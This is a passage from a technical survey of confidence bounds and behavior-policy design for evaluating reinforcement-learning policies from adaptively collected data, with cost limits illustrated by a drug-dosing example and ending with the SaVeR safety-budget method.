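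A confidence sequence avoids most of this increase. It also holds for every visit count at once, and it needs only about 4,300 rounds here. In the larger system, with the tuning constant $\rho$ set to 10, a confidence sequence for the average cost of a pair with between 100 and 10,000 visits is at most 18% wider than a bound for a fixed count. Madhow and colleagues do not use a confidence sequence, but this would be valid because the entries on each tape are independent.

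### Two error bounds

Let $q_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the true probability that the target policy reaches a pair at step $h$. Theorem 3.1 of Madhow and colleagues states, for costs between 0 and 1 and with the constant from the proof, that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\big|\hat J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi)\big|\ \le\ 2H\sum_{h,s,a}q_h^\pi(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{S\ln(HSAn/\delta)}{N_h(s,a)}}$$

for all deterministic policies at once. Pairs that the target policy never visits contribute nothing. This fits a point in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that evaluating a policy requires coverage only where that policy goes.

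Theorem 3.3 covers a single policy named in advance. It assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, every visit count reaches some number $m$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is then at most of order

$$\sum_{h,s,a}q_h^\pi(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big]}{N_h(s,a)}}\ +\ \frac{H^3S}{m},$$

where $V_{h+1}^\pi(s')$ is the expected remaining cost from the next state $s'$. The variance is large where chance decides between a cheap and an expensive future. Data are most valuable at such pairs and at those the target policy visits often.

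Theorem 3.3 needs another term when costs are random. Its proof treats the costs as known, and according to an appendix, estimating them changes only a constant factor. That is true of the worst-case bound, but not of the formula above. The drug example has one step and no later states, so the variance in the formula is zero and the formula implies an error that shrinks like $1/n$. But the side-effect rates are averages of random outcomes, so their errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Adding $\sum q_h^\pi(s,a)\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[c_h(s,a)]/N_h(s,a)}$, where $\mathrm{Var}[c_h(s,a)]$ is the variance of the observed cost, corrects the formula to leading order.

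Neither theorem is useful for a log of realistic size. In the system with 10 steps and 20 states, suppose each of the 80 state-action pairs receives an equal share of the visits at every step. The total cost is at most 10, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires about 1.6 billion episodes under Theorem 3.1 and about 200 million under Theorem 3.3. The term $H^3S/m$ in Theorem 3.3, which is supposed to be minor, is larger than the other term until the log holds billions of episodes.

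### The gap to fixed data

*Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) analyzes the same estimator for episodes from one fixed behavior policy. The table compares the number of episodes required for an error of at most $\epsilon$, omitting constants, logarithms and lower-order terms. Here $d$ is the smallest share of episodes in which any reachable pair appears at its step.

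| Policies covered | Fixed data collection | Adaptive data collection |
|---|---|---|
| One policy named in advance | $H^2/(d\,\epsilon^2)$ | $H^3/(d\,\epsilon^2)$ |
| All deterministic policies at once | $H^3S/(d\,\epsilon^2)$ | $H^4S/(d\,\epsilon^2)$ |

In both rows, adaptive collection costs a factor of $H$ in episodes, or $\sqrt H$ in the width of an interval.

The factor comes from how errors at different steps combine. Under fixed collection, one can read the log column by column, taking step 1 of every episode, then step 2 of every episode, and so on. The errors at step 5 average zero given all earlier columns, so errors from different steps are uncorrelated and partly cancel. In an adaptive log, the action at step 1 of the second episode may depend on what happened at step 5 of the first. Earlier columns then contain information about later ones, so the proof adds the absolute errors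 instead. For ten errors of size 1, this gives 10 instead of about 3.2.

To recover the best rates for fixed data, Madhow and colleagues suggest keeping the first $N$ records of every pair, where $N$ is the smallest visit count in the log, and discarding the rest. They argue that the remaining records are independent given $N$. This is doubtful, because $N$ depends on the outcomes. For instance, if the cautious collector in the two-trial example took the action twice, the first cost must have been 0.

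One repair is to fix a number $m$ before collecting the data and to estimate from only the first $m$ entries of every tape. These entries are independent whatever the collector does, and they are all in the log if every visit count reaches $m$. The estimate therefore fails with at most the usual probability plus the probability that some count is below $m$. Errors at different steps are uncorrelated again because they come from separate tapes. An analyst who prefers to use the observed $N$ can take a union bound over its possible values, which brings back the factor $n$ inside the logarithm. Fixing $m$ wastes data, though. If the rarest pair has 100 visits, every other pair can keep only 100 records too.

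The comparison at equal coverage also understates the case for adaptive collection. At a horizon of 10, the factor $H$ and the larger logarithm multiply the required number of episodes by about 20. Adaptive collection still needs fewer episodes if it visits the rarest pair more than 20 times as often, which it may well do. In a ten-step combination lock with two choices per step, random choices reach the end about once in 1,000 episodes, whereas a learner that remembers which choices worked can return there at will.

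### Good exploration on average is not enough

The condition on $m$ concerns the visits that actually occurred. Theorem 3.5 of Madhow and colleagues shows that assuming the collector explores well on average is not enough. In their example, the system moves at random to one of two states, where the action leads left or right. If the first episode reaches the first of these states, the collector goes left in every episode. Otherwise, it alternates between left and right. On average, even the rarest of the four combinations of state and action appears in about an eighth of the episodes. But in half of all runs the log contains no right turns, so it would be the same whether right turns were worth 0 or 1. For any estimator, there is a version of this system in which the error exceeds one half with probability of about a quarter, however long the log.

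A collector that avoids an action after an early high cost can behave in the same way. Suppose it gives the first patient the strong drug. If there is a side effect, it gives everyone else the mild drug, and otherwise it gives both drugs equally often. With a true side-effect rate of 0.5, the strong drug makes up a quarter of all doses on average, but half of the logs contain only one strong dose, followed by a side effect. Such a log is also likely if the true rate is 0.9. The 50–50 target policy has an expected cost of 0.30 if the rate is 0.5 and 0.50 if it is 0.9, so it meets the limit of 0.35 only at the lower rate. Any estimate from such a log is off by at least 0.10 for one of the two rates. Every estimator is therefore that far off in almost a third of all runs under at least one of the two rates.

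The danger disappears if the collector falls back to a policy that still explores. In the drug example, the behavior policy takes the strong action 10% of the time, so if the collector falls back to it, a log of 10,000 rounds will contain about 1,000 strong doses.

Valid confidence intervals are still possible despite the lower bound, but the collector's average behavior is not enough to guarantee, before the data arrive, that they will be narrow. With a single strong dose, a valid upper bound on the target policy's cost is far above 0.35, and a safety test correctly returns "not shown".

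### A simulation with UCB-VI

Bandit algorithms that favor promising actions tend to make average rewards look too low. Madhow and colleagues tested whether this also happens in episodes with several steps by running UCB-VI, an algorithm that acts on optimistic estimates of future reward. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes of five steps, in a system with two states and two actions. For every run, they also built a "shadow" log by running each of the algorithm's policies once more, independently, so that no episode in the shadow log influenced a later one. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times.

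For a poor target policy, the plug-in estimate from the adaptive logs was lower on average than the one from the shadow logs. For the optimal policy, it was higher. Madhow and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak. For the poor policy, both 95% confidence intervals for the average error included zero, and for the optimal policy, the difference may not be meaningful. The typical size of the error was the same in both kinds of log.

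The result does limit how large the bias can be. Over 10,000 runs, the standard error of the average is a hundredth of the estimate's standard deviation, so if the interval includes zero, a bias of more than about 4% of that standard deviation is unlikely. That is small compared with the bias of almost a fifth of a standard error that Hadad and colleagues found for a plain average in a bandit. However, the result comes from one very small system, and UCB-VI was maximizing reward rather than avoiding costs.

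Shadow logs are also a practical remedy: the collector runs every policy twice and learns only from the first run, so the second runs are independent of one another given the policies. Methods for fixed data with several behavior policies then apply to the second runs. Madhow and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the plug-in estimator in this setting by the bound for fixed data plus $H^2\delta$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\delta$ is the probability that the policies explore too little. With $H=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the extra term is 5, so the bound is informative only when $\delta$ is very small. Running every policy twice also doubles the total cost of collecting the data.

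### Beyond visit counts

Two other lines of work provide intervals for adaptively collected episodes without counting visits. In *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) assume only that each cost and next state follow the system's probabilities, given the current state and action and all earlier records. The choice of states and actions may depend on the past in any way, and the intervals don't require known propensities. This work covered adaptive data in processes with several steps before Madhow and colleagues did.

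The interval relies on a property of the true action costs. Let $Q(s,a)$ be a candidate for the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the target policy. For each record, compute

$$Q(s_i,a_i)-c_i-\gamma\,Q(s_i',a_i'),$$

where the analyst draws $a_i'$ from the target policy. For the true function, this difference has expected value zero given the past, so its running total is a martingale, even after multiplying each term by a function of $s_i$ and $a_i$. The method discards every candidate for which such totals are too large. The lowest and highest starting costs among the remaining candidates form the interval, which is valid for any number of records if the true function was among the candidates.

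Feng and colleagues stress that the width of this interval is known only after the data are collected. If the log consists of one transition repeated many times, no method can produce an interval that shrinks as the log grows. Knowing the width after collection is enough for a safety test.

In *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023) extend adaptive weighting from bandits to episodes with several decisions, including trials in which many patients are at different stages at the same time. The method requires known propensities and assumes that each action's effect on the final outcome is linear in known features. In simulations, unweighted intervals were either too narrow or too wide, while weighted intervals had almost exactly the right coverage.

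The theory behind these intervals is much weaker for long episodes. Suppose the collector finishes each episode before starting the next, propensities shrink like $t^{-\alpha}$, and an episode has $L$ decisions. The error of the normal approximation is then at most of order $n^{-(1-L\alpha)/10}$. With ten decisions, $\alpha$ must be below 0.1, whereas the corresponding result for bandits allows any value below 1. Even with constant propensities, halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as many episodes.

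### Converting the guarantees for fixed data

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, still finds notable gaps in the methods for adaptively collected data. Published theorems show that some of the earlier guarantees carry over, but for others this is only inferred from those theorems.

Importance-sampling tests are the easiest to extend from single decisions to whole episodes, because the same martingale argument works for both. The collector must log the propensities, and the analyst must know the largest possible weight in advance.

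Clipping the weighted values of one minus the scaled cost removes the need for a largest weight. Given the past, each clipped value lies between 0 and the threshold and has an expected value of at most $1-J_c(\pi)$. Hoeffding's inequality for martingales therefore gives a valid upper bound on the cost, provided the threshold is set using only earlier episodes. This extension to adaptively collected episodes is an inference, since Thomas and colleagues prove their clipped bound for independent episodes. The bound holds even when propensities shrink to zero. For the operator who halves the propensity of the strong drug after every side effect, the estimated cost of the 50–50 policy ends up near 0.55, which is uninformative but errs toward overstating the cost. *Optimistic Algorithms for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect* (2025) lists other martingale methods for finite samples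 that could replace the empirical Bernstein inequality.

SPIBB is harder to convert because its proof needs episodes from the baseline, and an adaptive log contains episodes from many policies. The user first has to name one baseline, and the collector has to run it in some of the episodes. Suppose a list of complete baseline episodes is drawn in advance, and the system reads the next one whenever the collector runs the baseline. The theorem of Laroche and colleagues applies to the first $k$ episodes on this list for any fixed $k$, and making it hold for all $n$ possible values of $k$ at once covers the number actually run. This argument is also an inference. Only visits during baseline episodes count towards the threshold. On the 25-state grid with a log of a billion episodes, the required threshold rises from 33 million visits to about 59 million. For a cost limit, the argument has to hold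 for the reward and the cost separately, each with half the error probability. The result is still a comparison with the named baseline, even if the learner has since found a better policy.

Whether guarantees for fitted Q evaluation extend to adaptively collected data depends on the function class. If the class is a separate table of values for each step, working backwards from the last step gives exactly the plug-in estimate, so the theorems of Madhow and colleagues apply. For neural networks and other classes, the bound of Le and colleagues relies on a concentrability coefficient that compares policies with a single data distribution, which an adaptive log does not have. The natural replacement is the share of visits that each state-action pair actually received, and Theorem 3.5 shows that the expected share is not an adequate substitute. A proof would also need regression bounds for dependent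 records.

The same applies to density ratios. The CoinDICE interval needs independent records. The interval of Feng and colleagues can replace it, but this requires choosing a class of candidates that contains the true action costs. The upper cost estimate in COptiDICE has no guarantee for either fixed or adaptively collected data.

So far the target policy was fixed before the analysis. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another survey, notes that nearly all off-policy intervals assume this. A policy found by searching the log needs a bound that holds for all policies at once:

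$$J_c(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \hat J_c(\hat\pi)+\sup_\pi\big|\hat J_c(\pi)-J_c(\pi)\big|.$$

Yin and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the policy with the highest estimated reward is nearly optimal. They also remove the factor $S$ from their bound, but only for policies whose estimated values are close to that maximum everywhere. The best policy within a cost limit usually gives up some reward, so the improved bound may not apply to it.

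It also usually randomizes, while Theorem 3.1 is stated only for deterministic policies. The guarantee still extends to randomized policies. Before an episode starts, one can draw an action for every state and step from the randomized policy and then follow those choices. A randomized policy is therefore a mixture of deterministic ones, with the same proportions in the real system and in the estimated model. Its error is an average of their errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

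A user still cannot compute the bound in Theorem 3.1, because it contains the target policy's true visit probabilities. OptPess-LP avoids this problem by adding margins to the costs. The raised costs are upper bounds for every policy at once, even though the algorithm collects its data adaptively. The margins depend only on the visit counts, so the same calculation should work for a log from any other collector. A user could instead choose the policy from the early episodes and test it on the later ones.

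The last column of the table separates published results from inferences.

| Method for bounding the cost | What adaptive collection requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with Hoeffding's inequality | Logged propensities and a largest weight known in advance | Proved |
| Importance sampling with clipping | Logged propensities, a threshold from earlier episodes and a martingale bound | Inference |
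| Normal intervals for episodes with several steps | Logged propensities that shrink slowly, adaptive weights and linear effects | Proved for large samples by Syrgkanis and Zhan |
| Plug-in estimator | Enough actual visits and bounds that hold for every visit count | Proved by Madhow and colleagues; the extra term for random costs is an inference |
| SPIBB, for reward and cost | A named baseline, run in part of the episodes, and a bound for every possible number of such episodes | Inference |
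| Fitted Q evaluation with tables | The same as for the plug-in estimator | Follows from the plug-in theorems |
| Fitted Q evaluation with other function classes | Actual coverage and regression bounds for dependent records | Unproved |
| CoinDICE | A replacement, such as the interval of Feng and colleagues | Replacement proved if its candidates include the true action costs |
| Any policy chosen from the log | A bound for all policies at once, or a test on later episodes | Proved for the data of OptPess-LP; inference for other collectors |

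## 2017 to 2024: Choosing the behavior policy that makes evaluation most accurate

An evaluator who has not yet collected data can choose a behavior policy to suit the evaluation. The target policy itself is usually not the most accurate choice, because it does not take an action more often when that action's cost is more uncertain.

### Sampling the noisy actions more often

Suppose there is one state, and a fixed share $b(a)$ of $n$ rounds goes to each action. If $\sigma(a)$ is the standard deviation of an action's cost, the sample-mean estimator (the plug-in estimator for a single decision) has variance

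$$\frac1n\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma(a)^2}{b(a)}.$$

Since the shares add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit for the sum:

$$\Big(\sum_a\pi(a)\sigma(a)\Big)^2=\Big(\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)\sigma(a)}{\sqrt{b(a)}}\sqrt{b(a)}\Big)^2\le\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma(a)^2}{b(a)}.$$

The two sides are equal when $b(a)$ is proportional to $\pi(a)\sigma(a)$, so this allocation is the best one. *ReVar* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2022) credits the rule to earlier work on bandits. Sampling actions in the target policy's own proportions is optimal only if all its actions are equally noisy.

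In the drug example, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so the strong drug should get 62.5% of the rounds instead of 50%. That lowers the variance only from $0.17/n$ to $0.16/n$. The gain is much larger when the target policy rarely takes a very noisy action. If an action has target probability 5% and variance 20, and the alternative has variance 0.01, the rule gives the noisy action 70% of the rounds, which cuts the variance to a tenth.

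Importance sampling needs a different rule. Its estimate also varies with the random choice of action, so the mean cost of an action matters as well as its noise. With $m(a)=\sqrt{\mathbb E[c^2\mid a]}$, the root mean square of the cost, the variance is

$$\frac1n\Big(\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2m(a)^2}{b(a)}-J_c(\pi)^2\Big),$$

and the same inequality shows that the best $b(a)$ is proportional to $\pi(a)m(a)$. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, print this rule without the square root. Taken literally, their version gains nothing: substituting $b(a)\propto\pi(a)m(a)^2$ into the formula always gives exactly the variance of running the target policy.

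In an extreme case, one observation is enough to estimate the expected cost exactly. Suppose the mild drug always costs 0.1 and the strong one always 0.5. If the behavior policy gives the strong drug five times out of six, the weighted cost is 0.3 whichever drug the patient gets. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a policy exists for episodes of any length if the system is deterministic and all returns are positive. Finding it requires already knowing the value being estimated.

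The table applies these rules to the original drug example, where side effects are random.

| Sampling plan and estimator | Share of strong drug | Average cost per round | Variance times $n$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target policy, plain average | 50% | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Exactly half the rounds for each drug, plain average | 50% | 0.30 | 0.170 |
| Sample-mean rule | 62.5% | 0.35 | 0.160 |
| Importance-sampling rule for the cost | 69% | 0.38 | 0.172 |
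| Importance-sampling rule for one minus the cost | 43% | 0.27 | 0.195 |

The last two rows differ because subtracting the cost from 1 changes the root mean square but not the standard deviation. An analyst who estimates 1 minus the cost to get a cautious bound should sample the strong drug less often than the target policy does.

The rule for estimating the cost itself exceeds the limit of 0.35, although the target policy stays within it. High costs have a large root mean square, so a behavior policy chosen only for accuracy favors the actions that a cost limit is meant to restrict.

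### Adjusting the policy during collection

The standard deviations and mean squares are unknown beforehand. One solution is to learn them while collecting the data.

Behavior policy gradient, the method of Hanna and colleagues, starts with the target policy and runs it for a batch of episodes. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the behavior policy to reduce the variance of the importance-weighted return $X$. The gradient of that variance is

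$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[X^2\sum_h\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\ln b_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big],$$

which the method estimates from the latest batch. A step against the gradient makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to $X^2$. Episodes with large returns that the current policy seldom produces therefore become more common. Each policy depends only on earlier batches, so the martingale argument for adaptive data applies and the average of all the weighted returns stays unbiased.

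In a 4×4 grid world, Hanna and colleagues compared estimates from 100 new episodes of the final behavior policy with estimates from 100 episodes of the target policy. The behavior policy's data gave a mean squared error 85% lower for a half-trained target policy and 31% lower for a fully trained one, whose returns already varied less. These figures don't count the episodes used to search for the behavior policy. The method also reduced the error on two control tasks, though only slightly on one, and it diverged in the grid world when the step size was too large.

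Another experiment added an action with a reward of 50. The rarer this action was under the target policy, the more the method helped, because it learned to take the action more often. If the 50 were instead the cost of an accident, the same method would learn to cause the accident more often.

ReVar, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, extends the sample-mean rule to several steps. They derive the optimal proportions for trees, meaning systems in which only one path leads to each state. Working backwards from the last step, they calculate

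$$B(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sqrt{\sigma^2(s,a)+\gamma^2\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)B^2(s')},$$

with $B=0$ after the end. The best share for an action is its term in this sum divided by $B(s)$. In one of their examples, the target policy picks left and right equally often. Going left brings a reward with variance 400 and leads to a state where both actions have variance 400. Going right brings a reward with variance 600, but both actions after it have variance 4. The one-step rule would go right 55% of the time, whereas the full rule goes left about 54% of the time to reach the noisier state.

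The formula assumes known transition probabilities. If every reward is fixed and only the next state is random, all the standard deviations are zero and the formula can't determine the sampling proportions, even though errors in estimated transition probabilities can still make the evaluation wrong. In systems where several paths lead to the same state, the optimal proportions at different steps depend on one another, and Mukherjee and colleagues use the tree formula as an approximation.

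ReVar replaces the unknown standard deviations with upper confidence bounds. At every step it takes the action whose visit count is furthest below its intended share, so the behavior policy changes even within an episode. For trees with known transition probabilities and bounded rewards, its mean squared error shrinks like $1/n$ and exceeds that of a collector given all the variances by at most order $n^{-3/2}$. In a simulated tree with 15 states, ReVar eventually matched that collector. It also outperformed on-policy sampling in a grid world that is not a tree.

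Whether the estimate is unbiased is less clear. Mukherjee and colleagues treat it as unbiased once every relevant action has appeared in the data, which is true for visit counts fixed in advance. ReVar's counts depend on the observed rewards. For side effects that occur less than half the time, the observed standard deviation rises with the observed rate, so ReVar will tend to return to a drug whose early patients had side effects and neglect one whose early patients had none. By the covariance formula of Shin and colleagues, this should make the average cost too low, which is the dangerous direction. The upper confidence bounds limit the effect because they keep bringing the collector back to neglected actions. (SaVeR, from 2024, extends ReVar with a safety budget.)

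Robust on-policy sampling aims only to make the data match what the target policy would produce on average. *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions that return 2 and 4 and a target policy that picks each half the time. After three rounds with returns of 2, 2 and 4, using the target policy for a fourth round would give an expected average of 2.75, whereas deliberately choosing the second action gives exactly 3, the true value.

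At every step, the method lowers the probability of actions that the data already contain too often. It estimates the policy's value with a plain average, without importance weights. In the limit of very large adjustments, it always picks the most underrepresented action. The action counts then stay close to their targets after $m$ visits to a state, whereas under random sampling they typically drift by about $\sqrt m$. Zhong and colleagues prove that in this limit the divergence between the observed and intended action frequencies shrinks like $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$. They also prove that the state visit frequencies converge to the right values, but not that the estimate is unbiased after a finite number of episodes.

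In the drug example, this means giving each drug to half the patients, as in the second row of the table. The variance falls from $0.21/n$ to $0.17/n$, and the rest comes from the randomness of the side effects, which balancing cannot remove. This is consistent with the bandit simulations of Zhong and colleagues, where the method's advantage over on-policy sampling grew when they moved the actions' average rewards further apart and disappeared when they increased the noise. The method had a lower error than both on-policy sampling and behavior policy gradient in all four of their test environments. Because the data resemble the target policy's, the costs of collecting them do too, so the method does not keep costs within the limit if the target policy exceeds it.

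### Learning the policy from earlier logs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, learn the behavior policy from existing records and keep it fixed during collection. (Liu and Zhang presented a shorter version at a conference in 2024.) If $G_h$ is the total cost from step $h$ onwards, their policy is

$$b_h(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_h(a\mid s)\sqrt{M_h(s,a)},\qquad M_h(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[G_h^2\mid s_h=s,\ a_h=a\big].$$

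This is the importance-sampling rule again, with the remaining total in place of a single cost. It is the best choice at step $h$ if the target policy chooses all later actions. A fully optimal policy would account for its own later choices, but calculating it requires the transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues prove that even the simpler rule, applied at every step, never gives a higher variance than running the target policy.

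Its advantage is that $M$ obeys an ordinary recursion. With $q_h(s,a)$ now standing for the expected total cost after an action,

$$M_h(s,a)=2c(s,a)q_h(s,a)-c(s,a)^2+\sum_{s',a'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s')\,M_{h+1}(s',a').$$

One can therefore run fitted Q evaluation twice, first to learn $q$ and then to learn $M$, using the first two terms, $2cq-c^2$, as the "cost" in the second run. This assumes that state and action determine the cost. When side effects are random, the observed value of these terms averages −0.08 for the mild drug, although $M$ should be 0.1. Replacing them with $c^2+2cV(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the expected remaining cost from the next state, would correct this.

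Errors in $M$ reduce accuracy but cause no bias as long as the learned values stay positive, because the importance weights use the propensities with which actions were actually chosen. Small errors reduce accuracy only slightly. Under Liu and colleagues' bound, learned values within 20% of the truth would lose at most about 7% of the variance reduction in the drug example, and values within 50% would still keep almost half.

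The cost rule never samples an action that certainly leads to no cost, since leaving it out does not bias the cost estimate. When the same data are also used to estimate reward, this omission can bias the reward estimate badly.

In a grid world with 1,000 states, about 50 new steps gave the same accuracy as 250 on-policy steps. With 27,000 states, the method needed 540 new steps to match 1,200 on-policy steps, or 420 when it had twice as many old records. Behavior policy gradient and robust on-policy sampling each needed 990 steps, but neither had the old records, which the comparison leaves out of the step counts. In two simulations of matching customers to resources, the variance was 49% and 42% lower than with on-policy sampling. None of these methods limits the cost of collecting data. SCOPE, from 2025, adds such a limit to the approach based on earlier logs.

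### Safety limits in one-step problems

The first designs with safety limits cover a single decision and keep the behavior policy fixed. Zhu and Kveton (2021) prefer a fixed policy in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, partly because adaptive collection biases averages and frequent updates are hard to run on a large website.

They want to estimate every action well, so they make the smallest propensity as large as possible. The constraint is that the behavior policy earn at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the baseline policy's expected reward, whatever the average rewards between 0 and 1 may be. With $\pi_0$ as the baseline, the problem becomes

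$$\max_b\ \min_a\ b(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(a)\ge\alpha\,\pi_0(a)\ \text{ for every action } a.$$

The constraint takes this form because any one action $a$ might give a reward of 1 while all the others give 0. A policy that chose $a$ with probability below $\alpha\pi_0(a)$ would then earn too little reward.

The usual practice is to mix the baseline with uniformly random actions. Suppose the baseline probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\alpha=0.8$. The best safe mixture has probabilities 0.205, 0.315 and 0.48. Zhu and Kveton instead start from the required minimums of 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48 and distribute the remaining 0.2 by always raising the smallest probability, which gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. They prove that no safe policy can make the smallest probability larger. Both this result and the safety guarantee are non-asymptotic.

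The constraint has a different meaning when the signal is a cost. In the drug example, if one minus the cost counts as the reward, $\alpha=0.8$ allows the strong drug up to 28% of the time. The largest importance weight for the 50–50 target policy falls from 5 to 1.8, and certification with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 1,900 rounds instead of 15,000. But the expected cost rises by about half, from 0.14 to 0.21. Limiting the expected cost to 20% above the baseline's, whatever the costs of the actions, is much stricter. Any action might be the only one with a cost, so no action's probability may exceed its baseline value by more than 20%. The strong drug can then be used in at most 12% of rounds, and certification takes about 10,400 rounds.

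Wan and colleagues keep the relative reward constraint, with $1-\epsilon$ in place of $\alpha$, but tailor the data to one question: how much better is the target policy than the baseline? Using importance sampling and no prior data, they solve

$$\min_b\ \sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{b(a)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad b(a)\ge(1-\epsilon)\pi_0(a).$$

The objective replaces every action's unknown mean square with a common upper bound. Without the constraint, the solution samples each action in proportion to the absolute difference between the two policies' probabilities of choosing it.

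In one example, the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), and the target policy uses (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Both choose the third action equally often, so data on it don't help compare them. With a tolerance of 20%, the best safe policy is (0.32, 0.28, 0.40), with an objective of 0.60. Mixing 80% baseline with 20% target policy gives 0.83. To evaluate the target policy alone, one replaces the difference in the objective's numerator with $\pi(a)$.

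For this one-step problem, Wan and colleagues prove that their policy has the smallest worst-case variance among all safe policies, for any number of rounds. The policy is safe for every possible vector of average rewards. If earlier data provide a confidence region for those averages, the policy only has to satisfy the constraint inside that region. This allows more exploration, but safety is then guaranteed only with the region's stated probability.

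They simulated ten actions over 500 rounds and repeated the experiment 2,000 times. Their policy estimated the difference more accurately than both the safe mixture and the design of Zhu and Kveton, with negligible violations. Dividing the rounds equally between target and baseline was slightly more accurate when the tolerance was very small, but had a considerable risk of breaking the limit.

When there are too many actions to sample each one, Wan and colleagues assume that the average reward is linear in known features and estimate it by regression. This is the only setting in which their accuracy claim is asymptotic. The objective they minimize approaches the true variance as the number of rounds grows, but they do not establish the error at finite sample sizes. The safety constraint still holds with its stated probability from the first round if the linear model is correct.

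## 2024: SaVeR, adaptive data collection with a running safety budget

SaVeR (Safe Variance Reduction) aims to estimate a target policy's reward accurately while incurring little more cost during data collection than a baseline policy would. It adapts its behavior policy over several steps. Mukherjee and colleagues built it by combining ReVar's sampling rule with a running total of the costs incurred.

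### The objective and the constraint

Let $b_1,\dots,b_K$ be the behavior policies for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, so that $n=KH$ is the total number of steps, and let $\hat J_r(\pi)$ be the plug-in estimate of the target policy's reward. The problem is

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_K}\ \mathbb E\big[(\hat J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi))^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^kJ_c(b_i)\ \le\ k\,u\ \text{ for every } k\le K,$$

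$$u=J_c(\pi_0)+\alpha\big(H-J_c(\pi_0)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy and $\alpha$ is a risk parameter between 0 and 1. The original version has a signal to keep high, whose running total must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. Replacing a signal $g$ between 0 and 1 with the cost $1-g$ gives the version above.

The allowance $u$ is the baseline's cost plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between that cost and the highest possible cost. In the drug example, if the baseline is "always mild", with an expected cost of 0.1, then $\alpha=0.1$ gives an allowance of 0.19 per round. Allowing 10% above the baseline's own cost would give only 0.11. The constraint is cumulative, so episodes below the allowance can offset later ones above it.

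The safety constraint can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the reward is 1 if the drug works and 0 otherwise, with success rates of 0.4 for the weak drug and 0.8 for the strong one. The most accurate plan for the 50–50 target policy gives the strong drug in 45% of rounds, and its estimate has variance $0.198/n$. An allowance of $\alpha=0.19$ permits the strong drug in only 22.5% of rounds, which raises the variance to $0.255/n$, so the same accuracy takes 29% more rounds. At $\alpha=0.2$, the strong drug can be given in 45% of rounds, so the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy.

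### Explore, sample or fall back

Before each episode, SaVeR computes a safety budget from upper confidence bounds $\bar J_c$ on the costs of the policies it has already run:

$$Z_{k-1}=(k-1)\,u-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\bar J_c(b_i).$$

It then chooses among three policies:

1. If the budget is negative, it runs the baseline.
2. If the budget is at least zero and $k\le\sqrt K$, it runs an exploration policy that visits all the state-action pairs relevant to the target policy.
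3. If the budget is at least zero and $k>\sqrt K$, it follows its estimate of the best sampling proportions.

SaVeR has an exploration phase because the best proportions favor actions with noisy rewards, so following them from the start could leave the costs of the other actions poorly estimated. With 10,000 episodes, the phase ends after episode 100. In the third case, SaVeR picks its actions as ReVar does.

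SaVeR's rule uses only the budget accumulated so far, whereas the conservative bandit algorithm of Wu and colleagues first calculates what the budget would be after the proposed action. SaVeR's budget is zero before the first episode, so it explores at once, and a costly first episode breaks the constraint immediately. As long as the confidence bounds hold, a nonnegative estimated budget implies a nonnegative true one, so the total can exceed the allowance by at most what a single episode adds.

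The budget formula as printed also subtracts an uncertainty margin for baseline episodes, although Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the baseline's cost is known. With this formula, in the drug example with 10,000 planned rounds, the baseline would have to run more than 9,000 times before the savings covered the margins. Using the known cost for those episodes removes the problem.

### A hard case with three actions

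A cost constraint can make the best sampling plan unattainable however long the experiment runs. Mukherjee and colleagues prove this with a single decision among three actions. With $\alpha=0.1$ and signals translated into costs, the actions are as follows:

| Action | Expected cost | Variance of the reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Safer action | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Unsafe action | 1 | 0.25 |

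The target policy picks each action a third of the time. Almost all the uncertainty about its reward comes from the unsafe action. Without a constraint, the best plan samples in proportion to the standard deviations, which are 0.032, 0.032 and 0.5, so the unsafe action gets 89% of the rounds. The mean squared error is then

$$\frac1n\Big(\frac{0.032+0.032+0.5}{3}\Big)^2\approx\frac{0.035}{n}.$$

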